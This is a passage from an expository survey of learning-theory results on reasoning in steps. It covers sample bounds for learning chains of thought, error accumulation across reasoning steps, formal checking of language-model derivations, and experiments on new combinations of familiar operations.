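Searching for the premises costs more still. Let N be the number of different basic statements in the background knowledge, such as "x is a squirrel", and let s be the number of statements that someone must keep in mind at once to check the proof. If each step combines the latest result with one premise, s is 2. Ge and Juba's sample bound grows in proportion to

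(N^(s−1) · ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (ηε)

The first term comes from replacing |H| with the number of proofs the search might return. Their upper limit on that number gives the following sample sizes for N = 20, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| Statements to keep in mind (s) | Examples if every violation is visible | Examples if one in ten is visible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28,000 | 280,000 |
| 3 | 375,000 | 3.8 million |
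| 4 | 3 million | 30 million |

Each increase in s requires a larger sample and multiplies the bound on the running time by N², here 400.

In Ge and Juba's example, the background knowledge is that all squirrels live in trees and eat nuts, and the question is whether all squirrels are grey. Their method first looks for a direct counterexample and accepts the conclusion if it finds none. Suppose it finds a brown squirrel that eats nuts and lives in a burrow. This squirrel contradicts the premise that all nut-eaters are grey, but not the premise that all tree-dwellers are grey. If no example contradicts the second premise, the method combines it with the background knowledge and concludes that all squirrels are grey. The guarantee covers this conclusion only if the background knowledge is true, and here it is false because the brown squirrel does not live in a tree.

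A single counterexample rules a premise out, so the method is certain to find a proof of the permitted size, when one exists, only if the missing premises have no exceptions. Ge and Juba could let the method tolerate a few counterexamples, but the failure rates of the learned premises would then add up again. They leave open whether a better guarantee is possible.

### Applying the guarantee to language models

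This kind of guarantee requires explicit premises, sound rules of inference and a fixed source of situations. A language model has none of these by default. Its knowledge is spread across billions of parameters, and its written steps may leave out what produced the answer. Nothing ensures that each step follows from the earlier ones, so a bound has to add up errors over steps as well as premises. Users also ask questions that differ from the training text. Even for questions like those in the text, η would be unknown, because writers choose which facts to mention.

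Valiant similarly concludes that no known soundness argument of this kind applies to current language models, which chain pieces of text. In the 2026 paper, Valiant proposes adding tokens that make relations explicit. In "Bob insulted Joe", one token would mark Bob as the person who insults and another would mark Joe as the person insulted. Valiant proves that, with these marks, a simple formula of a learnable kind can express rules like the one about revenge, as long as no relation occurs twice in a scene. If Sue likes Joe and Joan likes Bill, the marks no longer show who likes whom, and the formula may wrongly predict that Joan takes revenge on Bob. Valiant expects a trained model to learn something better than this formula, but presents the proposal as a heuristic that still needs experiments.

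A language model can also write its derivation in formal logic, so that an ordinary program can check it. *VeriCoT* (2025) translates each step of a chain of thought into a logical formula and uses a solver to test whether it follows from what the system has already established. *Prove What You Can* (2026) has a theorem prover check each derived claim against the statements the model cites for it, and sets aside any claim that fails. The share of claims that pass helps predict whether the answer is reliable.

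Such a check makes the inference sound, so the premises become the main source of error. *CPUNeSy* (2026) points out that many systems combining language models with solvers use the solver's result without checking whether the source text supports the premises. A premise may be false, or a wrong translation of a true sentence. If each of five premises is wrong, for either reason, in at most 1% of problems, then by the argument above a checked conclusion is wrong in at most 5% of problems from the same source.

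That 1% has to be measured on the premises that the derivations use. When a step doesn't follow, *VeriCoT* has the model generate a premise that would support it, then tests whether that premise is consistent with the established statements. A consistent premise can still be false, and a wrong conclusion will usually need a false premise to support it. Premises that a model adds to complete a proof may therefore be wrong much more often than those it takes from the text. *VeriCoT* can also use a language model to check whether the source supports an added premise, but this check is fallible too, and its error rate has to be included in the sum.

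## How many examples it takes to learn to reason in steps

A language model uses a single rule, learned from examples, to predict the next token. It has no list of premises whose failure rates we could add up, but learning theorists can ask how many examples a learner needs before it can apply such a rule correctly through a whole chain of reasoning.

### What ordinary bounds give for real networks

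The finite-class bound is of little use for a whole network. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has about 124 million parameters. Specifying them at 16 bits each takes about two billion bits. At an error of 5%, the bound requires about 14 independent examples per bit, or about 28 billion in total, and more for current models, which are far larger.

Counting the rules more cleverly doesn't produce a useful bound if the count still covers everything the network could learn. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on 50,000 images with random labels. The networks learned to reproduce the labels, but such a network can only guess on new images, because the labels have nothing to do with the pictures. The same networks did well on new images when trained on the true labels. A bound that depends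 only on the number of examples and the rules a network could represent is the same in both cases. It has to hold for the random labels, which makes it too loose to be useful for the true ones.

One way to reduce the number of examples needed is to count only the bits that describe the rule training found. If someone can compress the trained network to a million bits, using a code fixed before seeing the data, the number of examples needed to guarantee at most 5% error falls to about 14 million. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Lotfi and colleagues used this idea to prove that models trained in a highly compressible form predict new text better than uniform guessing does. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi and colleagues found that the guaranteed limit on the gap between performance on training text and on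 new text shrinks as models and their training data grow together.

These guarantees do apply to language models, but they bound only the average loss in predicting the next token. If a model writes 999 tokens of a solution correctly and gets one digit wrong, its average loss is low even though its answer is wrong. A guarantee for reasoning has to cover the whole chain, or at least its last token.

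### VC dimension

Many useful classes contain infinitely many rules, so ln|H| is infinite, but the rules may still be easy to learn. Take the rules that answer "yes" to every number at or above some cut-off, with one rule for each possible cut-off. A single number can get either label, depending on the cut-off, but two numbers can't get every combination of labels, because any rule that answers "yes" to 3 also answers "yes" to 5. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can label in every possible way, so for this class it is 1. For rules that answer "yes" inside some interval, it is 2. Intervals can produce all four labellings of two numbers but not all eight labellings of three, because an interval that contains 3 and 7 also contains 5.

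For a class with VC dimension d, the number of examples needed is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, up to a constant factor, and no learner can do better for every source of examples. The number depends on d because a small VC dimension severely limits how many ways the class can label a large set. Ten numbers can be labelled "yes" or "no" in 1,024 ways, but cut-off rules can produce only 11 of them. A class with VC dimension d can label N inputs in at most (eN/d)^d ways when N is at least d (Sauer's lemma). This count takes the place of |H| in the argument for finite classes.

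### One rule applied T times

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) applies these tools to chains of thought. In its framework, a rule f reads a string of tokens and adds the next one, repeating this T times. The last token is the answer, and the T − 1 tokens before it are the reasoning. The learner is given a class F that contains the true rule, along with m random questions. In one setting it sees the whole chain for each question, and in the other it sees only the answer.

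Suppose the tokens are 0 and 1, and the rule outputs 1 if the last two tokens differ and 0 if they are the same. Starting from 01, it outputs 1, then 0, then 1, so with T = 3 the answer is 1. Now suppose the learner knows only that the next token depends on the last two. There are 16 such rules, because each of the four possible pairs can lead to either token. The full chain shows what follows 01, 11 and 10, so only two rules fit it. Eight rules fit the answer alone, because many wrong rules also output 1 on the third step.

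Joshi and colleagues prove the following for binary tokens, where d is the VC dimension of F and O(·) hides a constant factor.

- If F is finite, (2/ε) · (ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough in either setting, whatever T is.
- If the learner sees only answers, O((T · d · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε) examples are enough.
- For some classes, the factor of T is unavoidable. With fewer than dT/2 answers, any learner will, for some true rule in the class, have at least an 80% chance of ending up with an error of 25% or more.
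- If the learner sees full chains, O((d · log T · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε) examples are enough.

The first result follows almost immediately from the usual proof for a finite class. Each rule in F, repeated for T steps, produces one way of answering questions, so there are at most |F| ways of answering.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives a simple class that shows how much full chains can help. Each rule has a hidden, infinite string of bits. If the prompt is the start of that string, the rule outputs the next bit. Otherwise it outputs 0. This class has VC dimension 1, because two prompts can both get a 1 only if one continues the other, and then the longer prompt already contains the bit that follows the shorter one. But the answers after T steps have VC dimension T.

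For example, let T be 1,000 and let the secret string begin with 1,000 zeros, followed by 1,000 coin tosses. The prompts are rows of 1 to 1,000 zeros, all equally likely, and the answer to a prompt of k zeros is coin toss number k. A learner that sees only answers learns at most one new toss from each example. It needs about 2,300 examples to see 90% of the prompts, and guessing the rest then gives an error of about 5%. A full chain also contains the answers to all the shorter prompts. After 29 chains, there is a 95% chance that at least one started from one of the longest 10% of prompts, in which case the learner has to guess at most 10% of the answers.

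### Counting prefixes

The proof for full chains treats each chain as T separate examples. A rule reproduces a chain exactly when it writes the correct next token after each of the chain's T prefixes, which consist of the question followed by the first 0, 1, …, T − 1 reasoning tokens. With m chains there are mT prefixes, and by Sauer's lemma the rules in F can behave in at most (emT/d)^d different ways on them. The bound depends on the logarithm of this number, which is d · ln(emT/d), so T contributes only d · ln T.

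If the training data includes only the answer to each question, it doesn't show which prefixes occurred. Different rules may produce different steps from the same question, so the proof has to allow for every possible continuation of each question. There are up to 2^T of these, and the logarithm of 2^T grows in proportion to T.

In a textbook version of the argument with explicit constants, the chance that some rule with an error above ε fits all m examples is at most 2 · G · 2^(−εm/2), where G is the number of possible behaviours on 2m examples. The table gives the resulting sample sizes for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, with the basic finite-class bound for comparison.

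| Steps (T) | 2^1000 rules, chains or answers | VC dimension 10, full chains | VC dimension 10, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,000 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| 1,000 | 14,000 | 9,200 | 407,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 14,000 | 13,400 | 400 million |

These numbers are enough, but a learner may need fewer. The lower bound for answers is dT/2, which is 5,000 at 1,000 steps. That is less than the 9,200 chains in the table, so these figures alone don't prove that chains are better at that length. They do at a million steps, because 13,400 chains are enough for any class with VC dimension 10, while some of those classes need at least five million answers.

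In the Tower of Hanoi, a constant error rate per move ruined long solutions. The full-chain learner can reach an error rate low enough for long solutions because it keeps only rules that make no mistakes in the training chains. If errors are independent, a rule with a 5% chance of any error over 1,000 steps must have an error rate of about 0.005% per step. The training data can support this because 9,200 chains of 1,000 steps contain 9.2 million tokens. Longer reasoning therefore needs only slightly more worked solutions, but someone still has to write out every step.

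The lower bound for answers also applies to reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers, because marking an attempt can't give the model more information about a question than the correct answer would. But pre-training has already exposed the model to many worked solutions, which can rule out most of the candidate rules before reinforcement learning begins.

### The same rule at every step

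These results depend on using the same rule at every step, as a language model does when it applies the same parameters to every token. Malach (2023) earlier studied chains in which each step has its own rule. In that setting, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to T even when the learner sees full chains, and Joshi and colleagues note that this is unavoidable without a shared rule.

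In column addition, every column uses the same 200 table entries, so a learner can apply what it learns from one column of a worked sum to all the others. If every column had its own table, a learner would have to learn 200,000 entries to add thousand-digit numbers.

When every step follows the same rule, the number of examples needed can depend on the length of the program instead of its running time. Joshi and colleagues develop this idea with Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape. If a machine has ten states and can read 0, 1 or a blank, its rule is a table of 30 entries. Each entry gives one of ten next states, one of two symbols to write and one of three moves, so there are 60³⁰ possible tables. By the basic finite-class bound, about 2,500 examples are enough for 5% error with 99% confidence, whether the machine runs for a hundred steps or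 a billion.

### Finding the rule

A learner can have enough examples and still be unable to find the rule that fits them. For the ten-state machine, a learner that sees every step can copy the table entries from the chains. One that sees only answers has enough information in principle but may have to search through about 10⁵³ tables.

Joshi and colleagues prove a gap of this kind for a much simpler class, linear thresholds. Such a rule gives a weight to each of the last d tokens, adds up the weights of those that are 1, and writes 1 if the total reaches a cut-off. Linear programming, a standard method, finds suitable weights quickly from full chains. Learning from answers alone needs at most about d² examples for any T, so the main obstacle is computing time rather than data. If a common assumption in cryptography holds, no algorithm can learn the class from answers alone in a time that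 grows only as a power of d, T and the length of the question.

The proof shows that repeated linear thresholds can imitate certain circuits built from a few layers of simple voting units. A method that learned efficiently from answers alone would therefore also learn those circuits, which would make it possible to break standard encryption schemes, including RSA. Joshi and colleagues consider this computational gap perhaps the biggest advantage of training on chains.

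The result concerns the hardest rules in the class, so reinforcement learning may still find good rules in practice, especially when it starts from a model that already gets some answers right.

### Removing the last dependence on length

In April 2026, Hanneke and colleagues proved that the factor of log T can be avoided, so longer chains need not be harder to learn. Their learner needs a number of chains that doesn't depend on T, although it can depend exponentially on the VC dimension. They also showed that, for answers alone, the VC dimension can grow with T at almost any rate from not at all to in direct proportion. The number of extra examples needed when the reasoning is hidden therefore depends heavily on the class.

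Seven months later, *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) gave a simple method that achieves the best possible rate for binary tokens. The algorithm draws several random samples from the training chains, with replacement, and finds a rule that fits each sample perfectly. It then writes a chain by choosing each token by a vote among these rules. The number of chains needed is O((d + log(1/δ))/ε), the same as for predicting a single token.

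Voting helps because different rules can fail at different steps, as long as most of them are right at each one. A single rule has to be right at all T steps, and a learner that returns just one fitting rule can't always avoid the factor of log T. The number of voters is log₂(2T/δ), rounded up, which for δ = 0.01 is 18 rules for 1,000 steps and 28 for a million. The guarantee is that on all but a fraction ε of questions, every token in the chain matches the one the true rule would produce.

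For larger vocabularies, Altabaa and colleagues show that their method is optimal up to a factor of log|Σ|, where |Σ| is the number of different tokens. They credit Li (2026) with a learner that is optimal for any vocabulary but impractical, because it has to compare all the chains that the class could produce for the training questions and the new question.

### Informative chains and mixed sources

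Two wrong rules may have the same error rate, but one may be much easier to catch from its working. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, built this into the finite-class bound. They replace ε in the denominator with a quantity I:

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / I

A rule is bad if its answers are wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. For each bad rule, q is the probability that its chain and answer both match the true ones on a random question. I is the smallest value of −ln q among the bad rules, which comes from the rule that is hardest to detect. The proof is the same as for finite classes, except that a bad rule now matches all m examples with probability q^m.

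Suppose every rule that answers more than 1% of questions wrongly also produces an incorrect chain on at least half of all questions. Then I is at least ln 2, or 0.69, instead of 0.01. For 2^1000 rules and 99% confidence, the number of examples needed falls from about 70,000 to about 1,000. If each chain states the whole rule, one example is enough. Chains don't reduce the number of examples needed if their text is unrelated to the answer.

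The last case conflicts with the maze experiments of Valmeekam and colleagues, where networks trained on search records from other mazes did far better than networks trained on paths alone. A record from another maze contains no information about the correct path, so the improvement must have come from something this theory leaves out, such as the extra computation or an easier training process.

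Training on reasoning chains can also do harm. Suppose the class contains a rule that gets every answer right but no rule that produces the chains in the data. Choosing the rule that best fits the chains then gives no guarantee about its answers, and a learner would do better to ignore the chains.

Mixing correct chains in different styles can also make learning harder. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) study two sources that always agree on the answer but reason differently. One supplies the chains for some questions and the other for the rest. Learning from either source alone would be easy, but they prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, learning from the mixture can be computationally hard, even though every chain is labelled with its source. The learner can imitate each style but can't tell from a new question which imitation to trust.

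This matters because real training sets combine many sources. MathInstruct, for example, draws on 13 collections, some with explanations in words and others with programs. The hardness disappears if the learner can submit one answer in each style and get credit for the better one, or if it can choose which sources to ask for reasoning chains on particular questions. Developers who filter their data for a uniform style may be avoiding the same difficulty.

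### Bounds that do grow with the chain

Not every analysis finds that length is almost free. Gan, Hao and Liu (2026), in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, start from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits overfitting by how much a learned system depends on its training data. Their bound on the average gap between the loss on training questions and the loss on new ones is

gap ≤ C · √(K · ln|A| / (2n))

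Here C is the largest possible loss, K the average number of tokens in a chain, |A| the size of the vocabulary and n the number of training questions. The product K · ln|A| is the most information that K tokens can carry. With a loss between 0 and 1, a vocabulary of 50,000, a million questions and chains of 1,000 tokens, the gap is at most 0.074. Chains of 4,000 tokens double this bound to 0.147.

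Gan and colleagues use this to explain why overly long reasoning can harm a model, since it may memorise complicated paths instead of general logic. The formula doesn't establish that, because it gives only an upper limit. The true gap may stay the same as K grows, and the results for a single repeated rule show that in some settings it need not grow. The bound also assumes independent questions from a fixed source, but in reinforcement learning the model keeps changing the data it learns from. Gan and colleagues acknowledge this and call their use of the bound a "conceptual proxy". Their loss measures the distance in meaning from a correct solution, and nobody can compute this distance for real text.

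Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, chose a problem simple enough for an exact formula instead of a bound. The task is linear regression, which means finding D unknown weights from L examples in the prompt. Each reasoning step improves the current estimate of the weights, using an update that a simplified attention layer has learned from M training tasks. If S is a matrix calculated from the examples and A is the learned update, then after t steps

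error in the weights = (I − (D/L) · A · S)^t · (true weights)

where I is the identity matrix. The same imperfect update acts at every step, so its flaws can shrink or multiply. When D, L and M are all large, the average error depends only on the ratios L/D and M/D, the noise in the training tasks and the number of steps.

With 100 unknown weights, 200 examples in the prompt and no noise, the formula gives a critical number of 350 training tasks. Above 350, the error falls exponentially towards zero as the chain of reasoning gets longer. At exactly 350, it falls much more slowly. Below 350, a longer chain improves the estimate at first and then makes it steadily worse, which Takanami and Pehlevan call overthinking. With only 50 examples in the prompt, the critical number is 600, and half of the original error remains even with unlimited training tasks and reasoning steps, because the prompt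 doesn't contain enough information to determine 100 weights.

In November 2026, Takanami and Pehlevan's follow-up, *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, added worked chains of gradient descent, a standard method that improves an estimate in small steps, to the training of a similar model. For 100 weights and 200 examples, the model learns the exact method once the number of tasks, multiplied by one less than the number of steps per chain, exceeds 100. For example, 101 tasks with two steps each are enough, as are 26 tasks with five. The model can then continue correctly for more steps than its training chains contain. With only 90 tasks of two steps, its error eventually grows with the square of the number of steps it takes.

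The formulas are exact for these models, and experiments with more realistic attention layers showed the same broad patterns. But each "thought" in these models is a list of numbers that is closer than the last to one correct solution. A step in a proof usually isn't a slightly better version of the previous step, so we can't use the critical numbers to predict when a language model will overthink.

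### What the theorems assume about the learner

The chain theorems come closest so far to the guarantee for reasoning described earlier, because some of them cover every step as well as the answer. But they require conditions that language models don't meet.

The strongest condition is that some rule in the class produced all the training chains. Text on the web comes from millions of people who reason in different ways and make mistakes, so no single rule fits it. The theorems also treat the true rule's chain as the only correct one. Hanneke and colleagues point out that a theorem may have several valid proofs, and this framework would count all but one of them as errors. If the true rule writes an unsound step that happens to lead to the right answer, the guarantee applies to that step too, so the learner will copy it.

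Most of the results require a learner that reproduces every training chain perfectly, whereas training on large collections of text leaves some error. Theorems for imperfect fits exist, but they need more examples and guarantee only that the learned rule will perform nearly as well as the best rule in the class.

The theorems don't solve the problem of size either. They show that learning one rule that makes T predictions takes few, if any, extra examples compared with learning to make one prediction, but d and ln|F| still measure everything the network could represent. For GPT-2 small, the bound still calls for about 28 billion full chains at 5% error.

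Like the basic bound, the theorems cover only questions from the same source as the training questions. They may therefore give no guarantee on a problem that combines familiar steps in an unfamiliar way, even if the learner satisfies every other condition.

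## Bounds for new problems built from familiar steps

When a problem combines familiar steps in a new way, there may be no sample of such problems to train or test on. A guarantee then has to start from the error rates of the separate steps. A short argument shows when those rates are enough to provide one.

### The first mistake in a chain

Suppose each problem has one correct chain of T steps, and the system chooses each step from the problem and everything written so far. Let εᵢ be the probability, over random problems, that the system gets step i wrong when given the problem and the correct earlier steps. Then the probability that the system gets the chain wrong is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T.

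1. A wrong chain has a first wrong step. Call it step i.
2. All the steps before it are right, so the system made this mistake from the correct state. That happens with probability at most εᵢ.
3. The first mistake must come at one of the T steps, so the chance of a wrong chain is no greater than the sum of these probabilities.

A chain of fifty steps, each with an error rate of 0.1%, is therefore wrong at most 5% of the time. If the errors were independent, it would be wrong 4.9% of the time, so the bound is nearly tight in that case. As with uncertain premises, the bound doesn't require the errors to be independent, but here each use of a rule adds its error rate to the total.

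An average failure rate can hide hard moves like those that can ruin a long Tower of Hanoi solution, but a move that fails 60% of the time adds 60 percentage points to the sum of the failure rates.

The bound doesn't depend on what the system does after its first mistake, so a tester can measure the error rates by giving the system correct partial solutions and checking only the next step. If the system gets 3,000 randomly chosen steps right, its average error per step is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, which gives the 5% limit for chains of 50 steps. Solving 60 complete problems without a mistake would give the same limit and also takes 3,000 steps. Testing steps separately therefore saves no work if complete problems are available, but it lets the tester use steps from other problems.

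Error rates measured on test problems apply to new problems only if the states in the new problems resemble those in the test. In column addition, the part of the state that matters is two digits and a carry, and four-digit sums already contain all 200 cases. A language model's state is the whole text so far, and a new combination of steps makes that text unfamiliar from the first line. The measured error rates still apply if the unfamiliar parts don't affect the model's output, or if a program removes them from its input. In the million-move Tower of Hanoi, each call to the model left out almost all of the history.

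### A theorem for models trained on single steps

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, build the first-mistake argument into a bound for a model that has seen examples of each step but no complete chains. Each step is k tokens long, and the model always writes the token it considers most likely. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token, and the loss is capped at a value B. If Lᵢ is the average loss per token at step i, measured from correct states, then

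loss on the final answer ≤ (B · k / ln 2) · (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T)

The factor k/ln 2 converts a step's average loss into a bound on its error rate. If the model's most probable token is wrong, the correct one has a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on that token is at least ln 2. Averaged over the k tokens of the step, the loss is at least (ln 2)/k. A step with average loss Lᵢ therefore has an error rate of at most k · Lᵢ / ln 2. With ten tokens per step and an average loss of 0.0001, the bound is 0.14% per step, or 7.2% over 50 steps. The true error rate can be much lower, because a model that gave every correct token a probability of 99.99% would have the same average loss and never make a mistake.

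The factor in front of the sum doesn't depend on T, but the sum usually grows with T. Liang and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in general. In their example, one mistake spoils every later step, and the probability that the final answer is wrong is at least half the sum of the error rates, provided that the sum is at most 1.

The losses in the theorem are true averages, but a developer sees only the losses on the training examples. With n examples of each step, the gap between the two sums is at most 3B · √(2T · ln(4/δ)/n), plus a term for the variety of rules the network could have learned, which also grows roughly as √(T/n). Analysing each step separately would give a bound proportional to T. The square root appears because one network handles all the steps, so a chance overestimate at one step can offset an underestimate at another. Four times as many steps therefore only double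 the bound, provided n stays the same. If the developer has to spread a fixed number of examples over more steps, the bound grows in proportion to T.

A matching lower bound shows that the √(T/n) is unavoidable. In its example, a chain tracks whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd or even. The learner chooses between two rules, one that switches between odd and even at every bit and one that never switches. Suppose there are about 100 steps, with 10,000 examples of each step, and 50.05% of the bits are ones. The switching rule is then slightly better, but a million bits aren't enough to show this reliably. A learner that picks the rule with the lower training loss will pick the worse one about 16% of the time. The bits in each problem are linked so that the tiny difference adds up, and the better rule gets 55% of final answers right, compared with 45% for the other.

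This example is limited because both rules are poor. Far fewer training examples can be enough if some available rule makes no mistakes, as the theorems on learning from full chains assume.

The upper bound is also too loose to certify a real model. For 50 steps of ten tokens, a loss capped at 4.6 and 95% confidence, keeping the first part of the gap from adding 0.05 or more to the final loss would require about 150 billion examples of each step. The theorem is more useful for showing how the error depends on the number of steps and examples.

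When the states at a step come from a different source than the training examples, Liang and colleagues add a term to the bound for that step. The term is the largest difference, over all the rules the network could learn, between the average loss on the new states and on the old ones. A simpler version uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to any event. If this distance is 0.1% at each step, each error rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the limit for 50 steps rises from 5% to 10%. If the new states never occur in training, the distance is 100% and the limit guarantees nothing.

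### Letter sequences and school mathematics

To test the theory, Liang and colleagues created Atom-Task, in which a model applies a list of operations to a sequence of Greek letters. The five operations are reversing the sequence, swapping letters in fixed pairs, doubling each letter, removing repeats, and moving the first letter to the end. Given αβγ and the list "double, reverse, swap", the sequence becomes ααββγγ, then γγββαα, then δδααββ.

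They trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 steps in total, arranged in chains of different lengths. The table gives its accuracy on new problems.

| Training chains | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps | 9 steps, trained to answer directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 steps | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% | 5.1% |
| 3 and 5 steps | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% | 5.7% |

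Writing out the steps helps, but the first row also shows the main weakness of measuring steps in isolation. If the model trained on single steps had kept the accuracy per step implied by its three-step score, it would have solved 77% of the nine-step problems instead of 22.3%, so its error rate per step must have risen as the lists got longer. This is likely because each written state includes the list of operations still to do, and single-step examples contain no long lists. Training on chains of three steps largely fixed this without increasing the number of steps the model saw.

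A second experiment comes closer to testing new combinations. One of the five operations appeared only in single-step training examples, while the longer training chains used the other four. The model's accuracy on nine-step problems was still between 66.7% and 87.1%, depending on which operation the longer chains omitted. If the operations in the test problems were chosen at random, roughly seven in eight problems would include the omitted operation, so the model must often have combined it correctly with the others.

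The written state must also contain the information needed for the next step. When Liang and colleagues omitted the running record of inputs and remaining operations from the chains, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

Liang and colleagues' results on GSM8K are weaker evidence for the theorem. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 30,000 worked solutions from another collection, selecting solutions that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer. The model then scored between 78.6% and 79.5% on GSM8K, about the same as with randomly chosen solutions (79.2%). But they describe the two collections as belonging to one family, so the shift between training and test problems was probably small. The model had also scored 64.4% before this training.

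### Leaving the correct path

The first-mistake argument assumes that any mistake makes the final answer wrong. In numerical work, a small early error may hardly matter, or it may grow. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies how errors of different sizes affect the final answer.

In their framework, a fixed procedure breaks a problem into a series of smaller questions, each of which can depend on the earlier answers. For 7 × 26, the questions and correct answers are:

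- 7 × 2 = 14
- 10 × 14 = 140
- 7 × 6 = 42
- 140 + 42 = 182

A model that has learned only single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition can compute 7 × 26 without having seen a product like it. Suppose the model computes 7 × 2 as 15 and also makes every sum one too large. Its last step is to add 150 and 42, and it answers 193, which is 11 more than the correct answer, 182. Zhang and colleagues split such an error into two parts.

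- **The error on the correct path.** If the model had received the correct last question, 140 + 42, it would have answered 183 instead of 182. This part is 1.
- **The error from leaving the path.** The model answered a different last question, and its answers to the two questions are 193 and 183. This part is 10.

The sum of the two parts, averaged over problems, is an upper bound on the expected loss of the final answer, called the reasoning risk. The bound follows from the triangle inequality and requires that correct answers to the smaller questions lead to the correct final answer.

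The first part is the ordinary test error on the last question, so it is small if the model learned such questions well. If each answer counts as either right or wrong, the second part is at most the chance of a mistake before the last step, which is at most the sum of the earlier steps' error rates. But if nearly every step is slightly off, those error rates are all close to 100% and their sum gives no guarantee, even though the final answer may be nearly right.

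Small errors in individual steps can still produce a large final error. Suppose people with an income of up to $30,000 receive an allowance of $2,000, and people who earn more receive nothing. If someone earns exactly $30,000 but a model adds up their income as $30,000.01, it will correctly conclude that this figure brings no allowance. The one-cent error becomes a $2,000 error, even though the model would have given the right allowance for the correct income.

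Zhang and colleagues call a function stable if a small change in its inputs changes its output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. They prove that the error from leaving the path can be as large as the loss allows if any one of three functions is unstable: the model's answers, the procedure that forms the next question, or the loss that scores the result. This holds even if the other two are extremely stable, the model's answer to every possible question is almost exactly right, and the error on the correct path is zero. In the allowance example, the model's answers are unstable because they jump at $30,000. Exact-match marking makes the loss unstable because it gives no credit to an answer that is off by a cent.

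This doesn't contradict the first-mistake bound. Their constructions use a single problem on which the model always makes an early mistake, so the step error rates already add up to at least 100%.

When all three functions are stable, the error from leaving the path is at most

½ · λ · φ · δ · α · d

Here d is the largest gap between the model's answer and the right answer on any question. The constant λ limits how much the loss can magnify a difference, φ limits how much the model's answers can, and δ limits how much the procedure can. For K questions, α is the sum 1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)^(K−2), unless φ is below 1 and δ is above 1.

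| Questions (K) | α if φδ = 0.9 | α if φδ = 1 | α if φδ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.5 | 10 | 16 |
| 51 | 9.9 | 50 | 1,164 |
| 101 | 10 | 100 | 138,000 |

The error stays bounded if φδ is below 1, grows linearly if it equals 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. For example, a model might work out a bank balance year by year, where each step adds half a cent of new error. If the balance grows by 10% a year, the total error after 50 years is $5.82. If the balance stays the same, the error is 25 cents, and if it shrinks by 10% a year, the error never reaches 5 cents.

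In the exceptional case, errors can grow exponentially even though φδ is below 1, because the procedure can build each question directly from the previous one, bypassing the model's answers. With φ = 0.5, δ = 1.5 and 51 questions, α is about 500 million.

Zhang and colleagues also construct cases that reach the limit exactly for any values of the constants, so nobody can improve the formula without further assumptions. But the formula is hard to apply to a language model, because researchers have no agreed way to measure the distance between two sentences and d depends on the model's worst answer to any question. The framework also assumes that someone has supplied the procedure for breaking up the problem, and finding that procedure is often the hardest part.

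### New combinations that failed

The most discouraging experiments on new combinations come from Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*. They trained models from scratch on short strings of letters with two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem requires two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before its answer.

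The models got every chain right on combinations from the training data. When they were trained on three of the four combinations and tested on the fourth, moving the first letter twice, they got 0.01% right. They always got the intermediate string right, so the errors came at the second step. Given ABCD, they would write BCDA and then fail to write CDAB. In the training data, the step after a move had always been the other operation, and Zhao and colleagues find that the models fell back on the most similar combination from training.

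The opposite happened when the models trained on the two operations in one order and were tested on the other. All the answers were right, but all the intermediate strings were wrong. The order doesn't affect the result, so the models could apply the operations in the familiar order and still answer correctly.

Changing the length or format of the problems also caused failures. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and often added or removed letters to get back to four. Models trained on problems with one number of steps failed on problems with other numbers of steps. Inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the question lowered accuracy, especially when the changes affected the letters or the names of the operations. The pattern was similar for models of different sizes, and for Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B after training on the same kind of problem.

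Zhao and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning can be a "mirage" produced by memorised or interpolated patterns. They are right about what these models learned, but training on three combinations of two operations does little to make a network learn the operations separately, because the rule "after a move, replace the letters" fits the training data perfectly. Further training generally corrected the problem, even when only about 0.015% of the data showed the missing combination. This suggests that the models could already perform the operations and had learned the wrong rule for choosing between them.

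The failures are also consistent with the first-mistake bound. The models were trained on a move as the second step, but only after the letter replacement. In the new problems, their error rate at the second step was nearly 100% after a correct first step, so the bound gave no useful guarantee.

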